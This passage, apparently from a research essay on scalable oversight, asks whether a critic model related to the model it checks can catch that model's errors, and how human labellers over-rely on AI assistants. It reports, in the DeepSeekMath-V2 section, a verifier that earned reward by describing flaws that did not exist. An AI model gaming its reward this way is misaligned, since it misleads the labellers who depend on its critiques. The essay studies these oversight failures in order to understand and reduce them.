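Better instructions can bring out some of this unstated knowledge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that, under general prompts, smaller open models judged proofs up to about 10% less accurately and up to about 25% less consistently than frontier models. With better prompts, one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-35B, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

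Training a critic to be helpful does not by itself make it good at judging whether answers are correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, rewarded a small critic according to whether another model's revised answer was correct. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either too often left wrong answers alone or too often called for changes to right ones. Rewarding correct verdicts first, and helpful critiques only afterwards, improved both the verdicts and the critiques.

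The reverse can happen too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match experts' scores for proofs and noticed that it could earn full reward for the right score while describing flaws that did not exist. A labeller who checked such a critique would find it baseless and might then accept a flawed proof. Adding a second model to check the critiques raised their average quality, as scored by that model, from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores.

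Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had built the proof writer from the verifier's weights, so a closely related model can catch errors that the writer misses, at least after being trained on expert scores to verify proofs.

It is harder to establish whether a model is especially bad at checking its own answers. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that self-critique was particularly difficult for the models of that time, and that critiques were least accurate on questions where the model was most uncertain. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of individual steps in difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But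 GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

Newer tests check critiques against known flaws, a reference that was missing for the summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors planted bugs in code to test CriticGPT, OpenAI's later critic. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) compares the flaws that models name with errors that experts annotated, some of which arose naturally in model-written answers. On most of its datasets, the frontier models of the time matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance.

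How well a model can check a fact depends on how much text about it the model has seen. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to open models and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts. GPT 5.4 correctly recalled the scores of basketball games from around 2013 half the time, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. The models often could neither recall nor verify winning lottery numbers, which people write little about. These are errors of the "not known" kind. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recall and verification.

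Davidson and colleagues also found an error that checking is especially likely to miss. When they retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. An assistant in this state would not object to an outdated claim. Smaller versions distilled from a larger model, which developers might choose as cheap assistants, had a wider gap between recall and verification. In the Gemini 3 family, the distilled versions also lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones.

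## CriticGPT: a code critic built from the same starting model as ChatGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tested a critic in conditions much closer to those of the argument. CriticGPT, which Nat McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, points out problems in code that ChatGPT has written. OpenAI started every version of the two models in the project, and their reward models, from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. The people who worked with the critic came from the pool of contractors who labelled ChatGPT's answers for training. In its public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to build such critics into its labelling process.

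GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the catch rates are out of date, but it is still difficult to measure what such a critic misses.

### Planting bugs to get known errors

To find out how often a critic misses errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. The OpenAI team paid contractors to plant them, a step the team called tampering. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

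1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs a critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside the contractor's own description of the bug, and rates whether each critique catches it.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score well.
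5. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search procedure makes it quote passages and comment on them. The procedure compares 28 candidate critiques by their reward score plus an adjustable bonus for each quoted passage.

A contractor who planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Contractors who compared critiques of unaltered code often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although GPT-4 judged that comparison.

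The check in step 2 makes the test harder for the critic. If a critic catches a bug on 90% of attempts, the bug passes the check 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A bug it catches on half its attempts passes 87.5% of the time, and one it never catches always passes. Contractors ran the check against ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, so the planted bugs are skewed towards errors that models closely related to ChatGPT tend to miss. The team did not strictly enforce the check, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

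### What the critic caught

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about fifty minutes on an answer, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, as did an ordinary ChatGPT instructed to act as a critic. The researchers thought the humans missed more bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries well and some bugs were difficult. A critic can make up for a short review even if it is closely related to the model that wrote the code.

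A second test used ChatGPT errors from answers that an earlier rater had scored low and in which that rater had identified a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. (OpenAI's announcement also gives a figure of 63%, but for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, a separate result that happens to be almost identical.) These preferences partly reflect style, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT catches errors. Together, the two tests still rule out the crudest version of the argument, that a model can't detect errors in the work of another model built from the same starting model.

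The team also trained separate models to judge, yes or no, whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug in their written critiques about 54% of the time. In the summarisation study, by contrast, the model had generally picked better answers through yes-or-no judgements than through critiques.

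Contractors who had help started with CriticGPT's comments already in the form, and could keep, edit or delete them and add others. Other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those written without help in 60% of comparisons. Contractors with help invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, though more than people working alone, and their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its output.

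An error that the critic overlooks has a good chance of surviving this kind of review. It is unclear whether over-reliance contributes, because that would require comparing how often trainers catch the bugs the critic missed with and without its help, as was done for X-ray readers. There is some evidence that trainers rely on the critic when it reports problems that don't exist, since OpenAI acknowledged that they sometimes mislabel answers after seeing such reports.

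### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. In a separate round without critiques, a second rater gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

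A critic built from the same starting model as ChatGPT found hundreds of errors that ordinary labelling had missed. But its help may not have been four times as effective as a second opinion, because the two percentages appear to have different bases. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% seems to be a share of all the answers in the second round. The paper does not report how many answers the critic flagged, but if it flagged a quarter, the assisted contractors marked down 6% of the whole set, no more than the unaided raters did. Some contractors may also have accepted baseless complaints from the critic, since these answers had no planted bugs to check them against.

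Contractors did not recheck answers in which CriticGPT found nothing wrong, and these would include any answers with errors that both it and ChatGPT miss.

### Errors that neither test contains

Testing a critic on errors that people have already caught can hide most of what it misses. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors, and a human rater and the critic each look for them.

| | Critic catches | Critic misses |
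|---|---|---|
| Human catches | 30 | 10 |
| Human misses | 15 | 45 |

A test built from errors that people caught uses only the first row, and gives the critic a catch rate of 75%, but the critic's catch rate over all 100 errors is 45%. If the critic caught 45 of the 60 errors that the human missed, its catch rate over all 100 errors would rise to 75%, but the test result would stay the same. The argument about shared mistakes mostly concerns the second row, because a labeller depends on the critic to catch those errors.

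Planted bugs avoid this problem because contractors know about them without having to find them. But ChatGPT did not write these bugs, and the researchers list this among their main limitations, noting that planted bugs are "quite different" from natural model errors. A planted bug replaces code that ChatGPT was likely to write with code that it might never have written, so a critic built from the same starting model may spot the change easily. Natural bugs may be harder for that critic to spot, because they are code that a closely related model was likely to write.

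Training on planted bugs can also give the critic new blind spots. Before the researchers added the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If contractors seldom think of a type of error, they will seldom plant it, and the critic will get little practice reporting it. The same pool of people then labels ChatGPT's answers. A critic can therefore acquire a blind spot that matters for labelling from the labellers as well as from a shared checkpoint.

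### Contest problems with a test suite

In an appendix, the researchers describe an experiment that avoids both kinds of selection. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the problem's test suite and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. They saw one critique of each solution from an early critic. The critiques made no significant difference to how often the contractors chose correctly.

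ChatGPT had made these errors itself, a test suite had identified them, and many were hard for people to spot. We would expect the critic to fail here if the weaker claim were true, but the researchers favour another possible explanation. They had to sample many solutions to get one that worked, whereas the critic had only one attempt to find the fault. Any critic of similar ability might have failed on problems this hard, whether or not it was related to ChatGPT.

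Separating the two explanations requires an unrelated critic to review the same errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with no human involved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 recent contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them and submitted final versions, which were scored on hidden tests.

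| Writer | Failed solutions | Fixed by the same model | Fixed by the other model | Working solutions broken by the same model | Working solutions broken by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures, so most of them were not permanent blind spots. Claude repaired five more, but it was also the stronger programmer on these problems, so the design can't separate the effect of ability from that of independence. GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude on Claude's ten failures, and it broke far more working code. A reviewer can also repair code without noticing the error, by writing a new solution that happens to work. In one case, Claude fixed a GPT-5.5 submission by removing formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading it.

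### Planted and natural errors in later studies

Later work supports the doubt about planted bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review code that describes computer hardware. It compared bugs that language models had made with bugs the researchers had inserted into the same designs by changing a single operation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 model-made bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones. Both rates are low, perhaps partly because the models were quick to reject designs, including about a fifth of the correct ones. An audit also found faults in the answer key, and the researchers attribute to these an initial result in which most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator.

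*BugPilot* (2025) reports a similar difference for coding agents, which had more trouble with bugs that other agents had accidentally introduced while adding features than with existing sets of synthetic bugs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish bugs a model had inserted on purpose from natural ones. A planted bug may therefore look realistic to an expert and still be unusually easy for a model to catch.

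Matching the types of error may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the inserted errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistakes the models made in multiplication, but training on them still failed to teach the models to correct themselves.

Planted errors are also a poor way to compare related and unrelated critics, because a related critic's special weakness, if it has one, should appear mainly on errors made by the model it is related to. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 150 planted errors and found no significant difference between a fresh session of the model that wrote the material and a top model from another developer. This result is weak evidence, both because the errors were planted and because Song's records of the same-model reviews lack the raw model output.

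### From better critiques to better labels

The CriticGPT team did not test whether using critiques to label data leads to a better trained model. They wrote that an ideal evaluation would train one model on labels made with critiques and another on labels made without them, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that it might not, because critics could remove some human biases but introduce others, and "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". Unlike random errors, consistent biases do not average out across labels. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that reward models can absorb unintended biases and quirks of the labelling process.

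Researchers have since tried other ways of training critics. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reduces the human role by rewarding a critique when it leads to a better revised answer. This avoids teaching the critic the labellers' oversights, but it removes people who might know something the models do not. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead trains a reward model that writes critiques partly on human-written ones. With the number of preference pairs fixed at 60,000, the reward model improved as the number of pairs with human critiques rose from zero to 12,000, evidently because people's reasons contained information that their preferences alone did not.

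### Same-model review after CriticGPT

OpenAI later built a code reviewer even closer to the model it checks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained as part of Codex, the company's coding model, so that the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs. Adding these abilities to a GPT-5 reviewer let it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

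The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Both response rates measure how useful the comments are and don't count errors that the reviewer misses. In a separate test on known problems, the reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when the researchers cut its reasoning budget.

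Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would errors that are harder to find. The known problems in this test came from an earlier review model's comments, which people then confirmed, so a problem that model missed could not enter the test. This makes the selection stricter than in the CriticGPT tests. Trębacz and colleagues judge from their practical measures that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on human code. They also report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. That is better evidence against widespread shared misses, since a bug can show up in use even if both the reviewer and the code's author overlooked it.

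In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as verification. Experienced engineers also found it hard to judge whether its comments on unfamiliar code were correct. Trębacz sometimes took an hour to discover that a comment that had looked wrong was right. Confirming a flaw can therefore be slow, and a labeller in a hurry may not finish checking.

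OpenAI now forbids some of its contractors to use their own AI tools for this work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an internal document that bars the people who check other contractors' work from using AI to review it or to write comments. Contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Under the ban, OpenAI could still supply critics itself, as it planned to in 2024. The ban addresses a less visible version of the problem, in which a contractor who is rating ChatGPT's answers privately asks ChatGPT for an opinion.

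DeepSeek has gone further towards automatic labels. When Shao and colleagues needed scores for new mathematical proofs, they first showed human experts several analyses by their verifier that pointed out possible flaws. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It sampled many analyses of each proof and had a model check any flaws they reported. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the procedure labelled the proof fully correct. The verifier was trained on these labels, and the proof writer, which was built from the verifier, was trained on the verifier's scores. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's proof-writing and verifying abilities. If every analysis missed a proof's errors, the procedure would have labelled that proof fully correct. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts'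 judgements, which suggests that the procedure did not often miss errors that experts would recognise.

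## Human raters with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong

The argument about shared mistakes depends on people following the assisting model even when it is wrong. Average accuracy can't show whether they do, because a large gain where the assistant is right can hide a loss where it is wrong. Researchers have to split the results by whether the assistant was right and compare each part with people's unaided accuracy.

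### What raters do with a wrong fact check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made this comparison at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether single sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate. The answer key for the 1,918 sentences was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking, so it came from the same model family as the chatbot. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

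They compared forms of help on the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or less. The verdict was right on only 60.5% of these. One group of crowdworkers had no assistant, and the other groups each saw a different selection of its output. All groups could do their own research online. The table compares the main versions with unaided work.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
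|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
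| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

When the assistant was right, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were right about 45% of the time (inferred from their overall accuracy of 69.8%), compared with 61% for unaided raters. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the assistant made little difference.

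This over-reliance happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the output could be misleading. In a further test, offering raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce it either.

Reliance on the assistant does not explain all the overlap between its errors and the raters'. Unaided raters were also less accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong, presumably because those sentences were harder. The reported figures combine cases where the assistant called a false sentence accurate with cases where it called an accurate sentence false, so they don't show how many of the chatbot's errors raters missed because of the assistant.

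### Leaving the confident cases to the model

Jain and colleagues chose those 280 sentences because they also tested *hybridisation*, in which a developer accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining cases to people. On the full set of sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical unaided rater. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, a majority vote of unaided raters beat the AI, with 71.3% accuracy. Using people only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they also saw the assistant's search results and quotations.

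The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| Method | Errors on the 1,638 confident cases | Errors on the 280 doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 125 | 111 | 236 |
| AI plus unaided raters | 125 | 80 | 205 |
| AI plus raters who saw quotations | 125 | 43 | 168 |

Hybridisation doesn't remove any of the 125 confident errors, because no person looks at them. All 125 would remain even if raters judged every doubtful case correctly. As the total number of errors falls, the share that are confident errors rises from 53% to 74%.

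These errors also matter most for the argument about shared mistakes. The AI's confidence here measures how consistently it reaches the same verdict, so an error it makes on every run gets full confidence and enters the labels without human review. Sending the confident cases to people would not help on average, because the raters were less accurate than the AI on those cases. A developer could have experts check a sample of them, which would at least show what kinds of error they contain.

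Hybridisation also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested hybridisation with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the items, and the model's confidence was of little use in identifying them. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

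Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on items it had got wrong. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on the items the model got wrong than they did without help. The result therefore fits the weaker claim that an assistant helps less on items it gets wrong, but does not support the stronger claim that its help makes people do worse on them.

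### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Assisted humans looked like much better judges in an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). People at a data-labelling company answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant built by Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. The others came from QuALITY and were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

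| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, which suggested that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Participants said they cross-examined the model, for example by asking it about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Bowman and colleagues were cautious about the result because they had only four participants per task after excluding the two who did best unaided, they revealed the correct answer after every question, and they saw people accept false claims that sounded confident.

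Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On MMLU, people who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got a wrong one (5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

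A rough calculation supports this. If people know the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guess among four options on the others, their unaided accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to 57.2% gives *k* ≈ 0.43. Now suppose they adopt the model's answer wherever they would have guessed. Asked directly, without the best method, the model was also right 57.2% of the time, so the team's accuracy would be

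$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

which is almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions people don't know as on those they do, which is generous. It still shows that a team can outperform both its members without anyone detecting a single flaw in the model's reasoning.

The transcripts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because people would send more messages about harder questions whatever their strategy. Deference also doesn't explain the QuALITY result as easily. On that task, hardly anyone knew the answers beforehand, and message counts had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, so they could check the model against the story itself.

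A labeller who follows the deference strategy corrects the assisting model only on questions they could have judged unaided, and approves its other answers. All the remaining errors are then the assisting model's own, and if that model is a copy of the trained model, the labels reward the trained model for making the same errors. A better assisting model makes fewer of these errors, but the labeller still catches none of them. As the questions get harder, *k* shrinks and more of the labels simply repeat the assisting model's judgments.

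Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition the authority on human preferences, so a labeller comparing two essays doesn't need help knowing which tone they prefer. But the labeller may not notice that a preference rests on a false statement, and an assistant that also believes the statement won't point out the error.

### Researching an answer with the model's own advice

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% but stayed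 below the model's 75%.

The conversations moved people towards the model's original answer when it was right and also, less strongly, when it was wrong. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong. On these 192 questions, people ended with the right answer 72 times (38%), below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer in the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions helps against unstable errors, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent, as a blind spot would often appear to be from outside.

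The main experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. About half also received six questions to guide their research, written by the same model whose answers they were checking.

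The guidance made no significant difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, close to GPT-4's own 75%. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants grew more confident in its answer after researching it. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that hasn't detected the error in its own answer will have difficulty directing a person to it. But the study didn't compare this guidance with guidance from an unrelated model, so GPT-4's general weakness on these subjects could explain the result equally well.

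Xu and colleagues found a clearer case of a model directing people to the wrong questions. They had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, passed the ones it was unsure about to people, and had the model assemble the final answer. When asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening. The method got none of the 17 deception items in the test right.

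Outside the randomised comparison, Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to do the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if the model's answer moved both good and bad researchers towards its own accuracy. If so, collecting several labels per item would remove fewer errors.

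The researchers stress that the null results apply to simple kinds of help, two-option questions and people without expertise. Experts would have more knowledge of their own to check the model's answers against.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The best counterargument is that over-reliance depends on what the assistant shows raters. In the DeepMind study, showing raters search results with selected quotations, but not the assistant's verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, slightly above the unaided 61.5%. Raters had to draw their own conclusions from the quotations, which could be sound even where the assistant had misread them.

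*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people checking AI-generated answers against a reference document. Passages from a keyword search tool let them work faster than the full document did, with comparable accuracy. Explanations by a language model were also fast, but people trusted them too much and became less accurate. Keyword search has the further advantage for labelling that it does not depend on what a language model treats as true. If a model related to the one being trained chooses the searches and quotations, it may never search for evidence against a claim that both models treat as true.

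In the DeepMind study, quotations no longer helped significantly when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later. Unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practice may explain part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% in the hybridisation test, because many of the raters who saw quotations had practised the task, while the unaided raters in the comparison had worked in the first round. Among practised raters, hybridisation reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

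Evidence can even make over-reliance worse when it accompanies a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The physicians seem to have treated a citation for wrong advice more as a reason to trust the advice than as a reason to check it, though advice with and without citations may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap.

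A citation is easier to check when it points to a few lines in a document the reader already has. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave law students recommendations on debt-collection cases, with the relevant passages highlighted in the court filings. Students with this help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. The gains were largest on requirements that students had to search many pages to check, where the help cut errors by up to 62%.

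Showing raters arguments for both verdicts also hides which one the model favours. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read the model's arguments for both options did better on the questions it had got wrong than people who did not, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Jain and colleagues saw no over-reliance when raters read two outputs with opposite verdicts, but those raters also gained nothing when the assistant was right, and they may have ignored the long text.

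A developer can also change when the labeller sees the assistant's output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement. Those labels still exposed some of their oversights, such as one on an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". People who judge first can still be misled. The physicians had also answered alone first, yet they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model gave a wrong one. But judging first leaves a record of each unaided judgement. With that record and expert labels for a sample of items, a developer can count how often people dropped a correct answer after seeing the assistant's.

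## Self-Correction Bench: whether a model can see its own mistakes

People often accept a wrong answer when the assistant endorses it, so it matters how often a model endorses its own mistakes or those of a copy. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake, a copy lacks it too. But if the model has the knowledge and fails to apply it while writing, a copy that reads the finished answer might easily catch the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is designed to distinguish these cases.

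### The same error in two positions

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers separating the user's turns from its own. Tsui takes a question with a wrong answer and builds two versions of the conversation. In the internal version, the wrong answer appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the external version, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model replies to them. A model that reaches the right answer in the external version but not in the internal one must have had the knowledge to do so.

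If *P*ᵢₙₜ and *P*ₑₓₜ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer in each version, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{int}}}{P_{\text{ext}}}$$

A gap of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model never corrects an error in its own turn. On school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of errors in the user's message and 65.5% of the same errors in its own turn, a gap of 0.33.

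Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot". The name is confusing because the model can correct these errors when someone shows them to it. Errors that the model doesn't recognise even then are blind spots in a stricter sense, but they add nothing to the gap.

The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 trivial ones (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school maths problems, and 448 real errors that a language model made in longer solutions. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the gap averaged 64.5%. On the school problems, these models corrected 88.1% of the errors in the user's message but only 18.3% of those in their own turn.

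### Why models pass over errors they could correct

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. On the school problems, the models corrected 79.6% of internal errors with the added word, up from 18.3% without it. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find the right answer.

Tsui traces the failure to training data. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. If this explanation is right, human labels helped cause the problem, because people who write or rate training answers prefer polished ones, and a model trained on their work seldom sees a writer make a mistake and then correct it.

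To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The gap fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. On the school problems, the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. It also became somewhat worse at correcting errors in the user's message on two of the three sets, but this explains only a small part of the fall in the gap.

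Models already trained to reason at length had a small gap, and sometimes a negative one. Training can therefore largely remove the weakness measured by the 64.5% figure, and the figure is weak evidence about newer models that reason before they answer.

The gap is also a reason to use a copy of the trained model as the assisting model. The copy receives the trained model's answer in a message, which is the external position, so it should catch errors that the trained model missed while writing. But this benefit depends on whether the trained model's real errors resemble those in the benchmark.

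### Errors the models had made themselves

Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on errors they had made themselves. The models had by definition left these errors uncorrected in their own turn, so there is no gap to compute. When the errors appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the task. For two of the models, these results can be compared with their results on other errors shown in the same position.

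| Error shown in the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B corrected | Qwen2.5-7B corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted into a trivial answer | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Inserted into a school maths solution | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Made by another language model in a maths solution | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Made by the model itself in a maths solution | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Made by the model itself on a factual question | 10.8% | 5.3% |

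Difficulty explains some of the drop. The model can often solve the problem behind an error inserted into a solution, so it has what it needs to notice the error, whereas its own errors come from questions it has already failed once. Still, leaving out the two hardest sources of maths problems raised the figures for the models' own maths errors only to about 12%.

Another reason inserted errors overstate what a fresh copy can catch is that a wrong digit seems to be easier to catch when a program inserts it at random than when it appears where a related model tends to go wrong. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* trained small models on inserted errors much like their natural ones, then showed each model errors made by a sibling, trained from the same base model on correct examples only. Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted errors in multiplication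 but only 20% of its sibling's. Qwen2.5 fell from 94% to 8% on small Sudoku puzzles, though only from 100% to 78% in multiplication.

The other 89% to 96% of the errors in Tsui's test are not necessarily blind spots. Tsui counts a reply as a success only if it reaches the right final answer, so a reply that spots the error but can't solve the problem counts as a failure, even though the warning would help a labeller. Some of these errors may also be like the flaws in OpenAI's summarisation study that the model could detect but didn't state, and better prompting might get the model to report them. In Tsui's published example, the user just states a wrong answer, whereas an assisting model would have instructions to look for mistakes.

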